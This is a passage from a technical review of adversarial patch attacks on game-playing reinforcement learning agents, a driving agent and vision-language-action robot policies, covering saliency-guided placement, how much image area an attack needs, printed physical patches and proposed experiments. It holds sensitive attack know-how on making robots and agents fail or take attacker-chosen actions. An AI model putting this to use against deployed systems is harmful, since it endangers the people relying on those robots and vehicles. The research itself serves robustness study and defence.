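Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured the quality of saliency maps without relying on people to interpret them. They compared five methods that alter parts of the image, including the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, on DQN agents in Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 observations from each game.

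One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. This should greatly change a map that reflects what the agent has learned. The blurring maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though this layer affects the action most directly. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the score, which sums changes over all actions. When they measured the change for only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer.

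Another test began with an image of black pixels or random noise, then restored the original pixels 84 at a time, starting with the brightest on the map. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues scored the recovery as the area under a curve, where a larger area is better. To separate the choice of action from the general value of the situation, they also measured the advantage, which is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the average Q-value over all actions.

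The results for Pac-Man show how much the starting image matters. SARFA, one of the five methods, scores a region by its effect on the chosen action relative to the others. It can alter the region with either black circles or blur:

| Map | Recovery of the advantage from a black image | Recovery from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA with black circles | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
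| Blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

No method did well on every measure. SARFA with black circles was the best of the four when the test started from a black image, but the worst when it started from noise, where a random map did better. Random maps also beat all the methods in the main comparison for Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test used noise and measured the advantage. They no longer did so when Huber and colleagues changed the content that two of the methods used to alter the image.

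A map made with black circles mainly shows where black circles have an effect. To predict where a trained patch would work best, an attacker would ideally make the map with trained patches, but that is the computationally intensive search the map was supposed to replace.

It also matters whether a saliency map uses the advantage or the plain Q-value. In Pac-Man, every method except SARFA frequently highlighted the displayed score. A high score suggests that the game is going well, so it can raise the Q-values of all actions without changing which one is largest. A map that measures only the Q-value of the chosen action could therefore lead an attacker to a region that affects the agent's value estimate but not its moves. An attacker who wants to change the agent's action should use a map that compares actions.

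### Whether unrestricted attacks concentrate by themselves

If an attacker can change the whole image and the changes still gather in a few places, the agent is probably vulnerable there. The few-pixel attack of Huang and colleagues drew a false ball in Pong, and the learned attack of Yu and Sun mostly altered the area around the ball and paddle. But the design of both attacks also favored concentrated changes, because the first limited the total change to the image and the second penalized it.

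A limit on the change to each pixel gives no such reason for the changes to cluster. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, and by the flip condition every pixel with a non-zero gradient can contribute. The clustered changes in the Crafter pictures from *CIVA* are therefore interesting, because the attack's only limit is 24 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. The attack targets DreamerV3, a model-learning agent with a memory of earlier frames.

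The evidence for this clustering is six frames chosen as examples. The study doesn't measure how much of the image the clusters cover, and it doesn't compare them with a saliency map of the victim.

Part of the difference may come from how each attack computes its steps. MAD and Illusory, two of the attacks compared in those frames, use only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, so their changes spread over the whole frame. *CIVA* changes pixels in proportion to the gradient, which leaves the unimportant ones nearly unchanged. A fair comparison would use the same kind of step for every attack.

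*CIVA* measures another kind of concentration. It collects 600 perturbations from a run of the game, each made up of 12,288 numbers, one for every colour value in a 64 by 64 frame. Just 32 patterns, added together in different proportions, account for more than 95% of the variation among these perturbations. The attack then uses only combinations of those patterns. In a walking task, it lowered the reward by 26%, compared with 7% for combinations of 32 random patterns.

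An attack can use a small number of patterns and still cover a large area. Brightening the whole frame, for example, is a single pattern that changes every pixel. An attacker with full control of an 8 by 8 patch can choose 192 values but covers only 1.6% of the frame.

The results for Pong also suggest that the clustering may not be general. *CIVA* cut the agent's score from 21 to 3. On a measure of structural similarity to the original frames, where identical images score 1, the altered frames scored 0.57 in Pong and 0.97 in Crafter. Most of a Pong frame is plain background, and faint noise on a plain background lowers this measure sharply. The attack therefore probably changed much of the background, though the measure doesn't show where the changes were.

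### Whether a patch can succeed where the agent normally ignores the image

The best evidence that ignored regions are safe is the control in Breakout. Recolouring the score and wall for whole episodes did no measurable harm, although it affected as many pixels as recolouring the bricks. An optimised patch in the same regions might still do harm, because it could contain edges and spots that the network responds to elsewhere on the screen, and recolouring a plain wall adds no such features.

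The design of the network makes it plausible that an agent is vulnerable in regions it does not attend to. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so a filter that responds to the ball in the middle of the court will also respond to a similar spot on the wall. The fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for each position. During training, the update to each weight is proportional to the activity of the feature feeding it. If a feature has never been active at some position, its weights there receive no training signal and may stay close to their random starting values. A patch that activates the feature there could then change the output in a way that training never corrected.

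If this explanation is right, regions that never change during training should be more vulnerable than those that change without affecting the game. An agent never sees a plain wall change, so it has no chance to learn that such changes don't matter. It does have that chance with the digits of a score display, which change constantly, although the Amidar agent evidently failed to learn to ignore them.

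The network's design also limits what some patches can do. An 8 by 8 patch in the extreme corner of the frame can influence only one of the 49 cells in the standard network's final grid of features, while the same patch near the centre can influence 25. Corners may therefore be harder to attack for reasons unrelated to attention, although a corner patch might still succeed because its single cell feeds all 512 units of the next layer.

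On present evidence, a highlighted region is a sensible place for an attacker to start, and a dark one isn't necessarily safe. An experiment that could settle how much protection being ignored gives would train patches in both kinds of region under the same conditions. Breakout would suit it well, since DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents are known to differ in how much they attend to the bricks. The experiment could go as follows:

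1. For each of ten agents per algorithm, make saliency maps with several methods and average them over many observations. At least one method should compare the chosen action with the alternatives.
2. Choose 12 windows of the same size and shape: four that all the methods rate as bright, four in between and four that all rate as dark. The three groups should lie at similar distances from the edge of the frame, so that their patches reach similar numbers of grid cells.
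3. In each window, test the plain background colour, random pixels, a recolouring of the original content, and a fixed patch trained for that window. Every trained patch should have the same limit on the change to each pixel, the same number of training steps and several random starts.
4. Play 30 new episodes with each kind of content, and record both the action flips and the loss of return.

For 40 agents, this takes 57,600 episodes, slightly fewer than measuring the lost return at every position for a single agent with ten episodes per position.

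Saliency maps would be a poor guide to where an agent is vulnerable if trained patches did about as much damage in dark windows as in bright ones, while random pixels in the dark windows did little. If the trained patches did much less damage in dark windows across all four algorithms, ignoring a region would protect the agent from attacks there, at least from patches of that size and strength. If the trained patches reduced the return to its minimum in every window, the experimenters would have to lower the limit on how much each pixel can change until the damage differed between windows.

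Repeating the test on DQN agents with small and large replay buffers would help separate the effect of attention from other differences between algorithms. A smaller buffer reduces attention to the bricks and makes recolouring them less harmful. If a smaller buffer also made trained patches over the bricks less harmful to agents that play about equally well, that would be much stronger evidence that agents are more vulnerable in the regions they attend to.

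## How much of the image must change

The minimum patch area depends on how much the attacker may change each pixel, whether the patch can move between frames and how many frames the attack changes. It also depends on whether the attacker wants to change one action, lower the agent's return or make the agent take a specific action.

### Converting between units

Studies measure the altered area against different totals. One pixel is 0.014% of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame but 0.0035% of the 28,224 values in a four-frame stack. Each pixel in the 84 by 84 frame corresponds to about 4.8 pixels on the console's 210 by 160 screen, and an 8 by 8 patch to a block about 20 rows high and 15 columns wide on that screen.

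The few-pixel attack of Huang and colleagues limits the total change rather than the area changed. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, it can fully change 0.1% of the stack's values.

Robot policies often receive two camera views. Lu and colleagues' main patch is 81 pixels wide and covers 13% of the view that contains it, or 6.5% of the two views together. A square covering 13% of an Atari frame would be about 30 pixels wide.

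The fraction of the image changed also doesn't show how many frames were attacked. Qu and colleagues ruined a Breakout game by changing one pixel in about six of 535 frames. If each change affected a single frame, the attack altered about one in every 630,000 pixels the agent received during the episode.

### Trading area against the size of the change

The flip condition shows how area and the size of the change trade off. Suppose the absolute gradients of the margin add up to $G$ over the frame and are spread evenly. A region covering a fraction $f$ of the frame then contains $fG$ of the gradient, and the smallest region that can flip the action is

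$$f_{\min}=\frac{m}{\epsilon\,G}$$

In the earlier worked example, the margin $m$ was 0.30 and $G$ was 60. If each pixel can change by up to 0.5, the attacker needs to alter 1% of the frame. This share rises to 5% with a limit of 0.1 and to 50% with a limit of 0.01.

Real gradients are uneven. The sensitive 8 by 8 patch in that example held 20% of the total gradient, so at a limit of 0.1, changing a 4 by 4 square inside it could flip the action. That square covers 0.23% of the frame, compared with the 5% needed when the gradient is spread evenly.

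Forcing the agent to take a specific action requires changing at least as much of the image as making it switch to any action other than its original choice, and usually more, because the attacker can't pick whichever alternative is easiest to induce. Lowering the agent's return is a different goal, and changing its action at a few well-chosen moments may be enough, as Lin and colleagues found.

The attack on robot policies in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) limits each change to 4 grey levels out of 255, or 0.016 on the scale above. Its sparse version alters only some blocks of the image, and the changes are almost invisible, but it still causes many failures.

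### Results on game-playing agents

The studies of game agents differ in nearly all of these choices. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study and victim | Area fraction | Size of change | Position | Frames attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues: DQN, Breakout | 0.014% of the frame | Any value | Searched for each frame | About 6 of 535 | Return fell from 224 to 13.7 |
| Huang and colleagues: DQN, A3C and TRPO, four games | 0.1% of the stack at $\epsilon=0.001$ | Any value | Scattered, chosen for each observation | All | Sharp fall in return |
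| Delfosse and colleagues: DQN and PPO, Pong | Well under 1% | Opponent's paddle hidden | Moves with the paddle | All | Return fell to the level of random play |
| Huai and colleagues: one Pong example | About 6% | Up to 0.12 | Fixed by hand | One | One action flip |
| Huai and colleagues: DQN and A3C, timing test | 23% to 25% | — | Fixed by hand | 10% | Return fell sharply or hardly at all, depending on the timing |
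| Chan and colleagues: DQN and PPO, six games | — | — | Fixed, chosen by lost return | All | — |
| Tong: DQN on Atari, PPO on Procgen | — | Same total as the whole-frame attacks | Fixed, chosen before training the patch | — | Comparable to FGSM and PGD |

The areas differ by a factor of more than 1,000, but that factor doesn't measure how fragile the Breakout agent was compared with the others, because the attacks with the smallest areas could use any pixel value and choose new positions as the game went on. The hidden paddle is an edit to the game, included here because a moving mask could produce the same observation.

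None of these studies plots return against patch area with everything else held constant. The two that choose a fixed region systematically are the only ones without an area figure in the table. The effect also depends on the agent being attacked. Recolouring the same Breakout bricks ruined the performance of DQN agents but barely affected A2C agents.

### Area needed to fool image classifiers

*PatchAttack* targeted image classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents. It changed about 3% of an ImageNet photograph on average to cause any wrong label and 10% to cause a chosen one. Its strongest version takes square pieces from a library of textures, each typical of one category, and pastes them onto the photograph until the label changes.

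That 3% depends on the attack as well as the classifier. On ResNet-50, grey rectangles placed by random search covered 18% of the image, while those placed by a reinforcement learning agent covered 6.6%. Letting the agent choose their colour reduced the area to 5.4%, and using textured squares reduced it to 3.1%. All four attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 73% to under 1%.

More searching also reduces the area. To make ResNet-50 choose a particular label, the attack covered 15.4% of the image with large squares and needed about 3,700 queries per photograph. With smaller squares, it covered 7.8% but needed about 15,700 queries, and its success rate fell from 100% to 97.6%. These averages are upper estimates of the area needed, since a longer search might find a smaller one.

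When the attacker wanted a particular label, plain rectangles found by random search succeeded on only 23% of photographs, even though they covered 72% of the image. According to the paper, this is because a plain patch can only remove information, while a particular wrong label requires new information. The same may be true of agents. Covering the ball might make a Pong agent choose badly, but making it choose "up" may require adding a false ball.

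One classifier in the study had been trained to resist faint noise over the whole image. Coloured rectangles covering 0.48% of the image reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to zero, whereas the rectangles had to cover 4% to 6% to do the same to ordinary classifiers. Resistance to faint noise therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a strong change in a small area.

### Area curves from robot policies

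The clearest curves come from robot policies. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action policy, on simulated tabletop tasks. They altered an ordinary picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step. The resulting patch looks fairly natural but pushes the robot towards an action the attacker chose, such as standing still.

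With white-box access, the attack had modest success when the patch covered up to 1% of the image. The success rate was 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%, and it reached 100% for larger patches. These rates are averages over three random starts.

"Success" here means any failed run, including those OpenVLA would have failed without an attack. On these tasks, it failed 15% of the time with no patch and 27% with the unaltered picture. At 2% of the area, the attack therefore made roughly 73% of the otherwise successful runs fail.

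Making the robot fail was also easier than controlling it. In Han and colleagues' main white-box tests, every run failed, but the robot took the attacker's chosen action on only 82% of steps on average, compared with 25% without a patch. They don't report how this rate changes with patch area, so the 2% result doesn't show how much area an attacker needs to control the robot.

The decline looks more gradual in one test where the attacker had no access to the victim model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trains patches on OpenVLA and tests them on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant that completes 97% of tasks without an attack. Its success rate fell to 80% with a patch covering 3% of the image, 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%.

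The average success rate declines smoothly because the four groups of tasks have their steep drops at different sizes of the altered area. Success on long tasks fell from 66% to 27% as the altered area grew from 3% to 5% of the image. On spatial tasks it fell from 69% to 28% between 5% and 7%, and on object tasks from 78% to 6% between 7% and 10%.

The agent's success rate on spatial tasks rose from 28% to 41% when the patch grew from 7% to 10% of the image. With 100 runs per group, some of this increase could be chance, and the larger patch, which was trained separately, may be a less effective attack.

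Lu and colleagues found the sharpest drop in success as the patch grew. Their robot policy completed 65.6% of tasks when the patch covered 3.35% of the input, but only 3.85% of tasks when it covered 3.96% of the input. For a square patch, that is an increase in width from 58 to 63 pixels. Random patches of the same two sizes left success at about 90%, so hiding slightly more of the scene can't explain the drop.

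A figure for the area of a patch needs a description of how the patch was trained, because a patch trained for one position may fail in another. Lu and colleagues trained a separate patch for each of four corners, and these patches reduced the policy's success rate to zero. When they moved the upper-left patch to the other corners without retraining it, the policy still succeeded on 93.5% to 95% of trials, about as often as with random pixels.

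Other studies have tested fewer sizes or started too high to find a threshold. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the image and found that every robot policy failed more often as the patch grew. *InfraPatch* (2026) attacked models that interpret infrared images. At 3%, 5% and 7% of the image area, its success rate on BLIP-2 was 77%, 86% and 90%. On LLaVA-1.5 it was 100% at all three sizes, so the area needed for that model could be anywhere below 3%.

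### Why a threshold might appear

As a patch grows, it can steadily reduce the margin between the agent's preferred action and another action, but the agent's choice won't change until the margin reaches zero. The share of observations on which the choice changes will jump over a narrow range of patch areas if most observations have similar margins, and rise gradually if the margins vary widely.

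Long tasks can make the curve even steeper. Suppose a run has 100 decisions, a single error ruins it, and errors occur independently. Error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% per decision would then ruin about 10%, 63% and 99% of runs. Real agents often recover from errors, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. A game's return may also fall more smoothly than a robot's success rate, because the return adds up many rewards, while a robot's run counts only as a success or failure.

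Attention layers are another possible cause. In the policy that Lu and colleagues attacked, the image encoder contains an attention layer, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another. The share of the squared change caused by their main patch that lay outside the patch's area rose from less than 1% just before that layer to 71% just after it. With a random patch, the share stayed below 1%.

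Most of this spread came from the patch changing both how much attention each position received and the information that attention carried. The two changes multiply, so doubling both would quadruple this part of the effect, which could produce a steep curve. However, Lu and colleagues examined the mechanism only with their main patch, which is larger than the patches on either side of the drop. They did not test whether the spreading begins between 3.35% and 3.96%.

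*DRIFT* (2026) found that a small patch can capture a large share of attention in $\pi_0$, another robot policy. The patch region made up 3.5% of the blocks into which the network divides the image. Without the patch, the word "bowl" in the robot's instruction directed 1.7% of its attention there. With the patch, the figure was 28% to 33% over the first three steps of a failed run. (These are the network's own attention weights, not a saliency map.)

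*When Robots Obey the Patch* suggests that a patch takes control of the robot once it is large enough to overlap the regions that matter for the robot's actions. This explanation fits poorly with the paper's own setup, which places patches where they don't cover the objects in the scene. It seems more plausible that the patch captures the model's attention without overlapping those regions.

The standard Atari network has no attention layers, so attention can't cause a threshold in it. It could still have one because of similar margins or accumulating errors.

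Some apparent thresholds may result from how the patch was trained. Han and colleagues found that results varied most between random starts at 2% to 3% of the area, where the curve was steepest, and not at all once every patch reached 100%. Near the threshold, one patch may work while another of the same size fails. Training only one patch per size could therefore make the curve look sharper than training several would.

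### Hiding most of the screen

In *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks*, Shao, Kong and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only a square window of the screen and could move it while playing. The default window was 100 pixels wide, which hid 70% of the 210 by 160 pixel screen.

These are the scores of A2C agents with the standard convolutional network after 10 million training steps:

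| Game | Full screen | Window showing 30% | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 3,171 | 2,665 | 2,091 |
| Breakout | 381 | 119 | 1.7 |
| Qbert | 9,248 | 549 | 164 |
| BeamRider | 5,486 | 445 | 364 |

BeamRider's score had something like a threshold in window size. It was about 430 with windows 70 and 100 pixels wide, which show 15% and 30% of the screen, but 1,498 with a 130-pixel window, which shows 50%. Shao and colleagues explain that enemies fire from about 100 pixels away, so only the largest window could show the player's ship and the attacking enemy together. The threshold depended on the distance between two objects, so another game would have a different threshold or none. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose steadily with window size, from 451 to 926 to 1,588.

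Hiding part of the screen differs from an attack because the agents had millions of steps to adapt to the window, and the pixels inside it were unaltered. The Breakout agent kept nearly a third of its score with 70% of the screen hidden, whereas Qu and colleagues removed 94% of a DQN agent's return by changing one pixel in a few frames. Changing one pixel removes almost no information, so the damage must come from how the network responds to the change.

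Agents that have always seen the whole screen would probably cope worse if part of it suddenly disappeared, so these scores can't replace a plain-colour control in an attack study.

### The experiment that is missing

Researchers could measure how an agent's return varies with the area of the attacked region, while keeping the limit on the change to each pixel fixed. A reasonable experiment would use five agents for each combination of algorithm (DQN or PPO) and game (Pong, Breakout or Freeway).

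1. Use square windows 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 40 pixels wide, which cover between 0.014% and 23% of the frame. Each window should contain all the smaller ones.
2. Measure a separate curve for each of three limits on the change per pixel, such as 0.03, 0.25 and the full range. Add the change to the original pixels and clip the result.
3. Place the windows around the most damaging point found in earlier episodes. As a control, place them around random points.
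4. At both kinds of position, compare a trained patch with random content, in which each pixel moves up or down by the full limit at random.
5. Keep the position and content fixed for the whole episode and apply the change to every new frame as it arrives.
6. Repeat each condition with five independently trained or randomly drawn patches, and play six new episodes with each.

With 30 agents, this comes to 86,400 episodes and 7,200 trained patches. The random positions would show how much the attacker gains from choosing a good position, and the random content would show how much of the effect comes from the pattern. Since some pixels are already black or white, the experimenters should also report the average change after clipping.

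Raw scores aren't comparable across games, so the main measure could be

$$\text{damage}=\frac{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the average return and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random play. A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the agent plays no better than chance. The experimenters should also count action flips, because flips that begin at a much smaller area than the loss of return would show that the agent can absorb some mistakes.

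Testing windows that contain one another helps check whether the attack was trained well. An attacker with a larger window can leave the extra pixels unchanged, so the best possible attack can't be weaker than in a smaller window. If a larger patch does less damage, by more than chance would explain, a better patch exists that training didn't find. This reasoning wouldn't hold for a fixed patch that replaces the pixels, because it has to cover the extra area with something.

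Each agent's curve should be plotted separately before averaging. If the agents all had sharp thresholds but at different areas, the average would still slope gently, much as it does over the four groups of robot tasks.

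## Patches fixed in the scene: driving agents and robots

The area fractions reported so far belong to regions with fixed image coordinates. A sticker on a wall or a tabletop has no single area fraction, because the share of the image it fills depends on where the camera is. The replacement formula still describes it, but the mask and the visible content now change from step to step:

$$o'_t=(1-M_t)\odot o_t+M_t\odot W_t(p)$$

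Here $p$ is the pattern as printed, $W_t(p)$ is its appearance from the camera's position at step $t$, and $M_t$ marks the pixels where it is visible. The attacker chooses the pattern and where to put it. The movements of the camera and of other objects then determine $W_t(p)$ and $M_t$.

Distance has a strong effect, because doubling it cuts the patch's area in the image to a quarter. A square that fills 8% of the view from one metre away fills about 2% from two metres. If the camera then views it from 60 degrees to one side, foreshortening halves that to 1%. Over the same range of areas, Han and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA went from complete to modest success. Distance also blurs fine detail, because each image pixel averages over a larger piece of the pattern.

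The attacker can't recompute the pattern at each step either, so the same pattern has to work from every view along the victim's path. But the attacker needs no access to the victim's software while it runs. The camera records the pattern as part of each frame, so the attacker doesn't have to rewrite frames the agent has already stored.

The difference between a patch fixed in the scene and one with fixed image coordinates depends on the camera. In Pong and Breakout the view never moves, so a patch fixed to the court would stay on the same pixels. The patch in *DRIFT* covers part of a robot's gripper and is seen by a camera on the robot's wrist, so it stays in the same place in the image as the arm moves around the room.

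### A pattern on the ground that steers a driving agent

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021), Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues attacked an agent that plays CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above. The agent is fairly similar to the Atari agents. It learned by an actor-critic method over 100,000 episodes, and it receives a stack of four greyscale frames. Its actions are continuous values for steering, acceleration and braking, so the study measures how far these values move rather than counting action flips.

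The attacker controls a rectangle of ground beside the road, 25 pixels wide and 30 tall. If the frames are the game's usual 96 by 96 pixels, the rectangle covers about 8% of the image when fully in view. As the car drives past, the rectangle shifts and turns in the image.

Buddareddygari and colleagues designed an attack that steers a vehicle toward an outcome chosen in advance. Earlier attacks with roadside signs and painted roads had mostly tried to push the vehicle away from its normal actions, without choosing where it ended up. They specified a target picture, such as the car off the road to the right, and looked for a single pattern that would bring the scene as close as possible to that picture over 25 steps. The attacker needs white-box access to the agent. The attacker also needs a learned model of how the scene changes after each action, because a small early steering error affects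 every later frame.

They tested a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, and compared each learned pattern with ten random ones in the same place. The change in actions is the mean squared difference from the actions without a pattern:

| Road | Change in actions, random pattern | Change in actions, learned pattern | Change in reward, random pattern | Change in reward, learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
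| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −18% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −11% | −32% |

The car reached the chosen location on all three roads but didn't fully match the target orientation. On the straight road, it turned right and went partly off the road, but in the target picture it is completely off.

On the right turn, the learned pattern reduced the agent's reward by 32%. Random patterns on the other two roads changed the agent's actions slightly more than this but did not reduce its reward. As with action flips, the direction and timing of the errors mattered more than their size.

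The pattern had a larger effect when it was allowed to be brighter. It replaces the ground instead of adding to it, so the study's limit on pixel values caps its brightness. A cap of 0.1 leaves the rectangle almost black, and the change in actions on the straight road was then 0.064, no more than a random pattern caused. The change was 0.069 with a cap of 0.3, 0.107 with 0.5 and 0.126 with 0.9.

The attack also worked less well when the rectangle was partly or fully out of view. When Buddareddygari and colleagues extended the time window from 25 steps to 30, the scene matched the target less closely because the rectangle left the view during the extra steps. Moving the rectangle away from the road put part of it out of sight and weakened the attack, while moving it closer left the attack as strong or made it stronger.

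These position tests moved the rectangle, but the search for each pattern replayed the same start on the same track. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a car that approached at a different speed or from another lane. A real roadside pattern would have to work across different speeds and lanes.

### A printed patch and a small robot

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a patch on a physical robot. They used an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera, and a DQN that had learned to drive it around a closed playground by going forward, turning left or turning right. During training, the DQN earned 3 points for moving the robot forward and lost 10 if it hit anything. Pan and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply adversarial attacks to a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning.

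They made patches meant to trigger the action the DQN rated worst, printed them and mounted them at five positions relative to the robot. At each position they tested 50 viewing angles, from 60 degrees on one side to 60 degrees on the other:

| Attacker's access | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| Black-box | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

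The patch's position mattered more than access to the weights, at least for this robot. Moving the white-box patch from the front to the left weakened the attack by 22 percentage points, while losing access to the weights weakened it by 4 to 10.

Even so, Pan and colleagues' patch kept more than half of its success rate in every position. Lu and colleagues' patch lost nearly all its effect when they moved it to another corner of the image, probably because they optimised each patch for one spot, whereas Pan and colleagues prepared theirs for varied positions, rotations and lighting.

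The robot tests have no control with a meaningless printed picture. A robot with only three possible actions may sometimes choose badly when any unfamiliar object appears in front of it, so the pattern may not be responsible for some of the 55%. In a driving simulator, Pan and colleagues found that random noise over the whole frame did not lower the agent's score, but faint noise is too different from a sheet of paper to serve as that control. The percentages also describe the robot's response from set viewpoints, and a wrong turn doesn't always end in a collision.

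### A patch under the object a robot has to handle

Most recent work on patches in a scene concerns robot arms, and the policies discussed here were not trained with reinforcement learning. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ learned to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which learn actions from demonstrations and also learn from video how a scene will change. All six contain transformers. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups.

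*One Patch, Many Policies*, from November 2026, puts a square patch 25 centimetres wide on the table underneath the object the robot has to pick up. The patch stays on the table when the robot lifts the object, and the arm and other objects can hide parts of it. The simulator renders it correctly for both a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist.

The attacker trained the patch on FastWAM alone and then used it unchanged on the other four policies. The table gives success rates over 400 runs per condition:

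| Policy | No patch | Random patch under the object | Trained patch under the object | Trained patch at three other places on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 35% | 76% to 85% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% | 80% to 91% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 41% | 77% to 88% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% | 75% to 86% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93% | 76% | 24% | 50% to 77% |

Placing a square with random content under the object lowered FastWAM's success by 33 points, more than half of the total drop. Training the content lowered it by another 27 points. Random content lowered the success of the other four policies much less, so the trained pattern accounts for most of their drop.

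The advantage of placing the patch under the object is large and appears in all five policies, but two things could exaggerate it. The study didn't test a random patch at the other three places, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of clutter near the object. The attacker also trained the patch under objects, which puts it at a disadvantage anywhere else. Lu and colleagues' patches worked in every corner they were trained for, so a patch trained for the middle of the table might also do better there than this one did.

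A second experiment used six tasks in which the robot must move two objects. The attacker shifted the same patch from under the first object to under the second. The five policies together then completed 10 of 300 runs. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had already moved the first object correctly.

So the patch did little harm when it was merely in the scene, possibly because it fills much more of the wrist camera's view once the gripper approaches it. If so, the attacker can choose which step of a task fails by where they place the patch, without changing its pattern. An attacker limited to a fixed region of the image would have to switch the patch on at the right moment to get the same effect.

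### Putting the patch where attention is high

An attacker who can read a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on every other part, can use them to choose where to place the patch.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA with a patch. Their attacker sees only the beginning of a run and must then use one patch for the rest of it. The attack divides the image into 16 by 16 blocks and finds the 3 by 3 square of blocks, 3.5% of the image, that receives the most attention from the words of the instruction.

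On average, 81% of runs failed when the attacker had watched 30 steps, and 59% when it had watched 10. Both figures include runs that would have failed without the attack, which are roughly a quarter of OpenVLA's runs on these tasks. Using attention from only the last frame before the attack worked slightly better than averaging over all the frames seen, by 3 points in the 30-step case. The scene had changed since the start of the run, so older attention was probably out of date.

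Wang and colleagues also found that, across ten tasks, placing the patch by attention gave a higher failure rate than placing it randomly. Random placement is a weak baseline, and they leave stronger ones to future work. A region that gets a lot of attention from the instruction probably contains the object the instruction names. A patch there can cover the object, and covering it with anything might make the robot fail. Putting a plain grey square in the same place would test this.

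They then printed a patch 18 centimetres wide and stood it in the workspace of a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The camera was fixed above the table, so this patch also stayed in one place in the image. It had to withstand printing, lighting and camera noise, but not changes of viewpoint. This experiment also had no control print.

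*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used attention to choose a scattered mask. This attack, mentioned earlier, changes pixels by at most 4 grey levels and recomputes the change for every frame, so a printed object couldn't deliver it. Changing only the 10% of image blocks with the most attention made OpenVLA fail in 91% of runs, the same as changing the whole frame. With a limit of 2 grey levels, both versions made it fail in 39% of runs, compared with 24% without an attack.

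Changing the other 90% of the picture therefore added no measurable effect, which suggests that OpenVLA is sensitive mainly to changes in the blocks it attends to. Zhang and colleagues don't check this with a mask of randomly chosen blocks. Their algorithm, as written, also leaves faint random noise outside the chosen blocks, but noise of that strength over the whole frame raised the failure rate by less than two percentage points. The attention in their pictures falls mainly on the robot's own arm, so a mask drawn around the arm by hand might have worked just as well.

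### Patches that draw attention to themselves

An attacker can also place a patch where the network pays little attention and make the network attend to it. The patch in *DRIFT*, for example, drew about 30% of the attention from the word "bowl".

A patch covering 2% of the wrist camera's image stopped $\pi_0$ from completing 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. In five closely examined runs, the policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps. Without the patch, it waited until around step 46, when the gripper had reached the bowl. With the patch, the arm kept moving with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the bowl averaged 18.6 centimetres.

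The attention measurement covers one task and three steps and doesn't include a random patch, so it is weak evidence that the robot failed because the patch distracted it from the bowl. Any strange square on the gripper might attract some attention without harming the robot.

Other studies suggest that distraction is more of a side effect. *When Robots Obey the Patch* trains its patch on an objective with several parts, one of which rewards drawing attention from the instruction's words. OpenVLA-OFT completed 61.5% of its tasks when attacked with a patch trained on the full objective. Removing the attention part raised this to 62.5%, a difference well within chance for 400 runs. Removing the part that pushes the image features away from their normal values raised it to 85.75%.

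In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention routes inside unattacked policies to see which routes the policies need. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$, they blocked all attention between the words and the image while the network was reading its inputs. It still completed 77% of the tasks in LIBERO's spatial group, compared with 98.5% normally. The "bowl" measurement comes from a task in the same group. If the policy can complete most of these tasks with attention between words and image blocked, diverting a third of one word's attention seems unlikely to explain almost total failure.

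This argument has gaps, because the two policies may differ and false information arriving through attention could do more harm than no information. But the attention routes that matter clearly vary between models and tasks. Shi and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ almost always failed if its action outputs couldn't attend to the image, while OpenVLA always failed if its action outputs couldn't attend to the text. A map of one model's attention weights may therefore be a poor guide to where another model is vulnerable.

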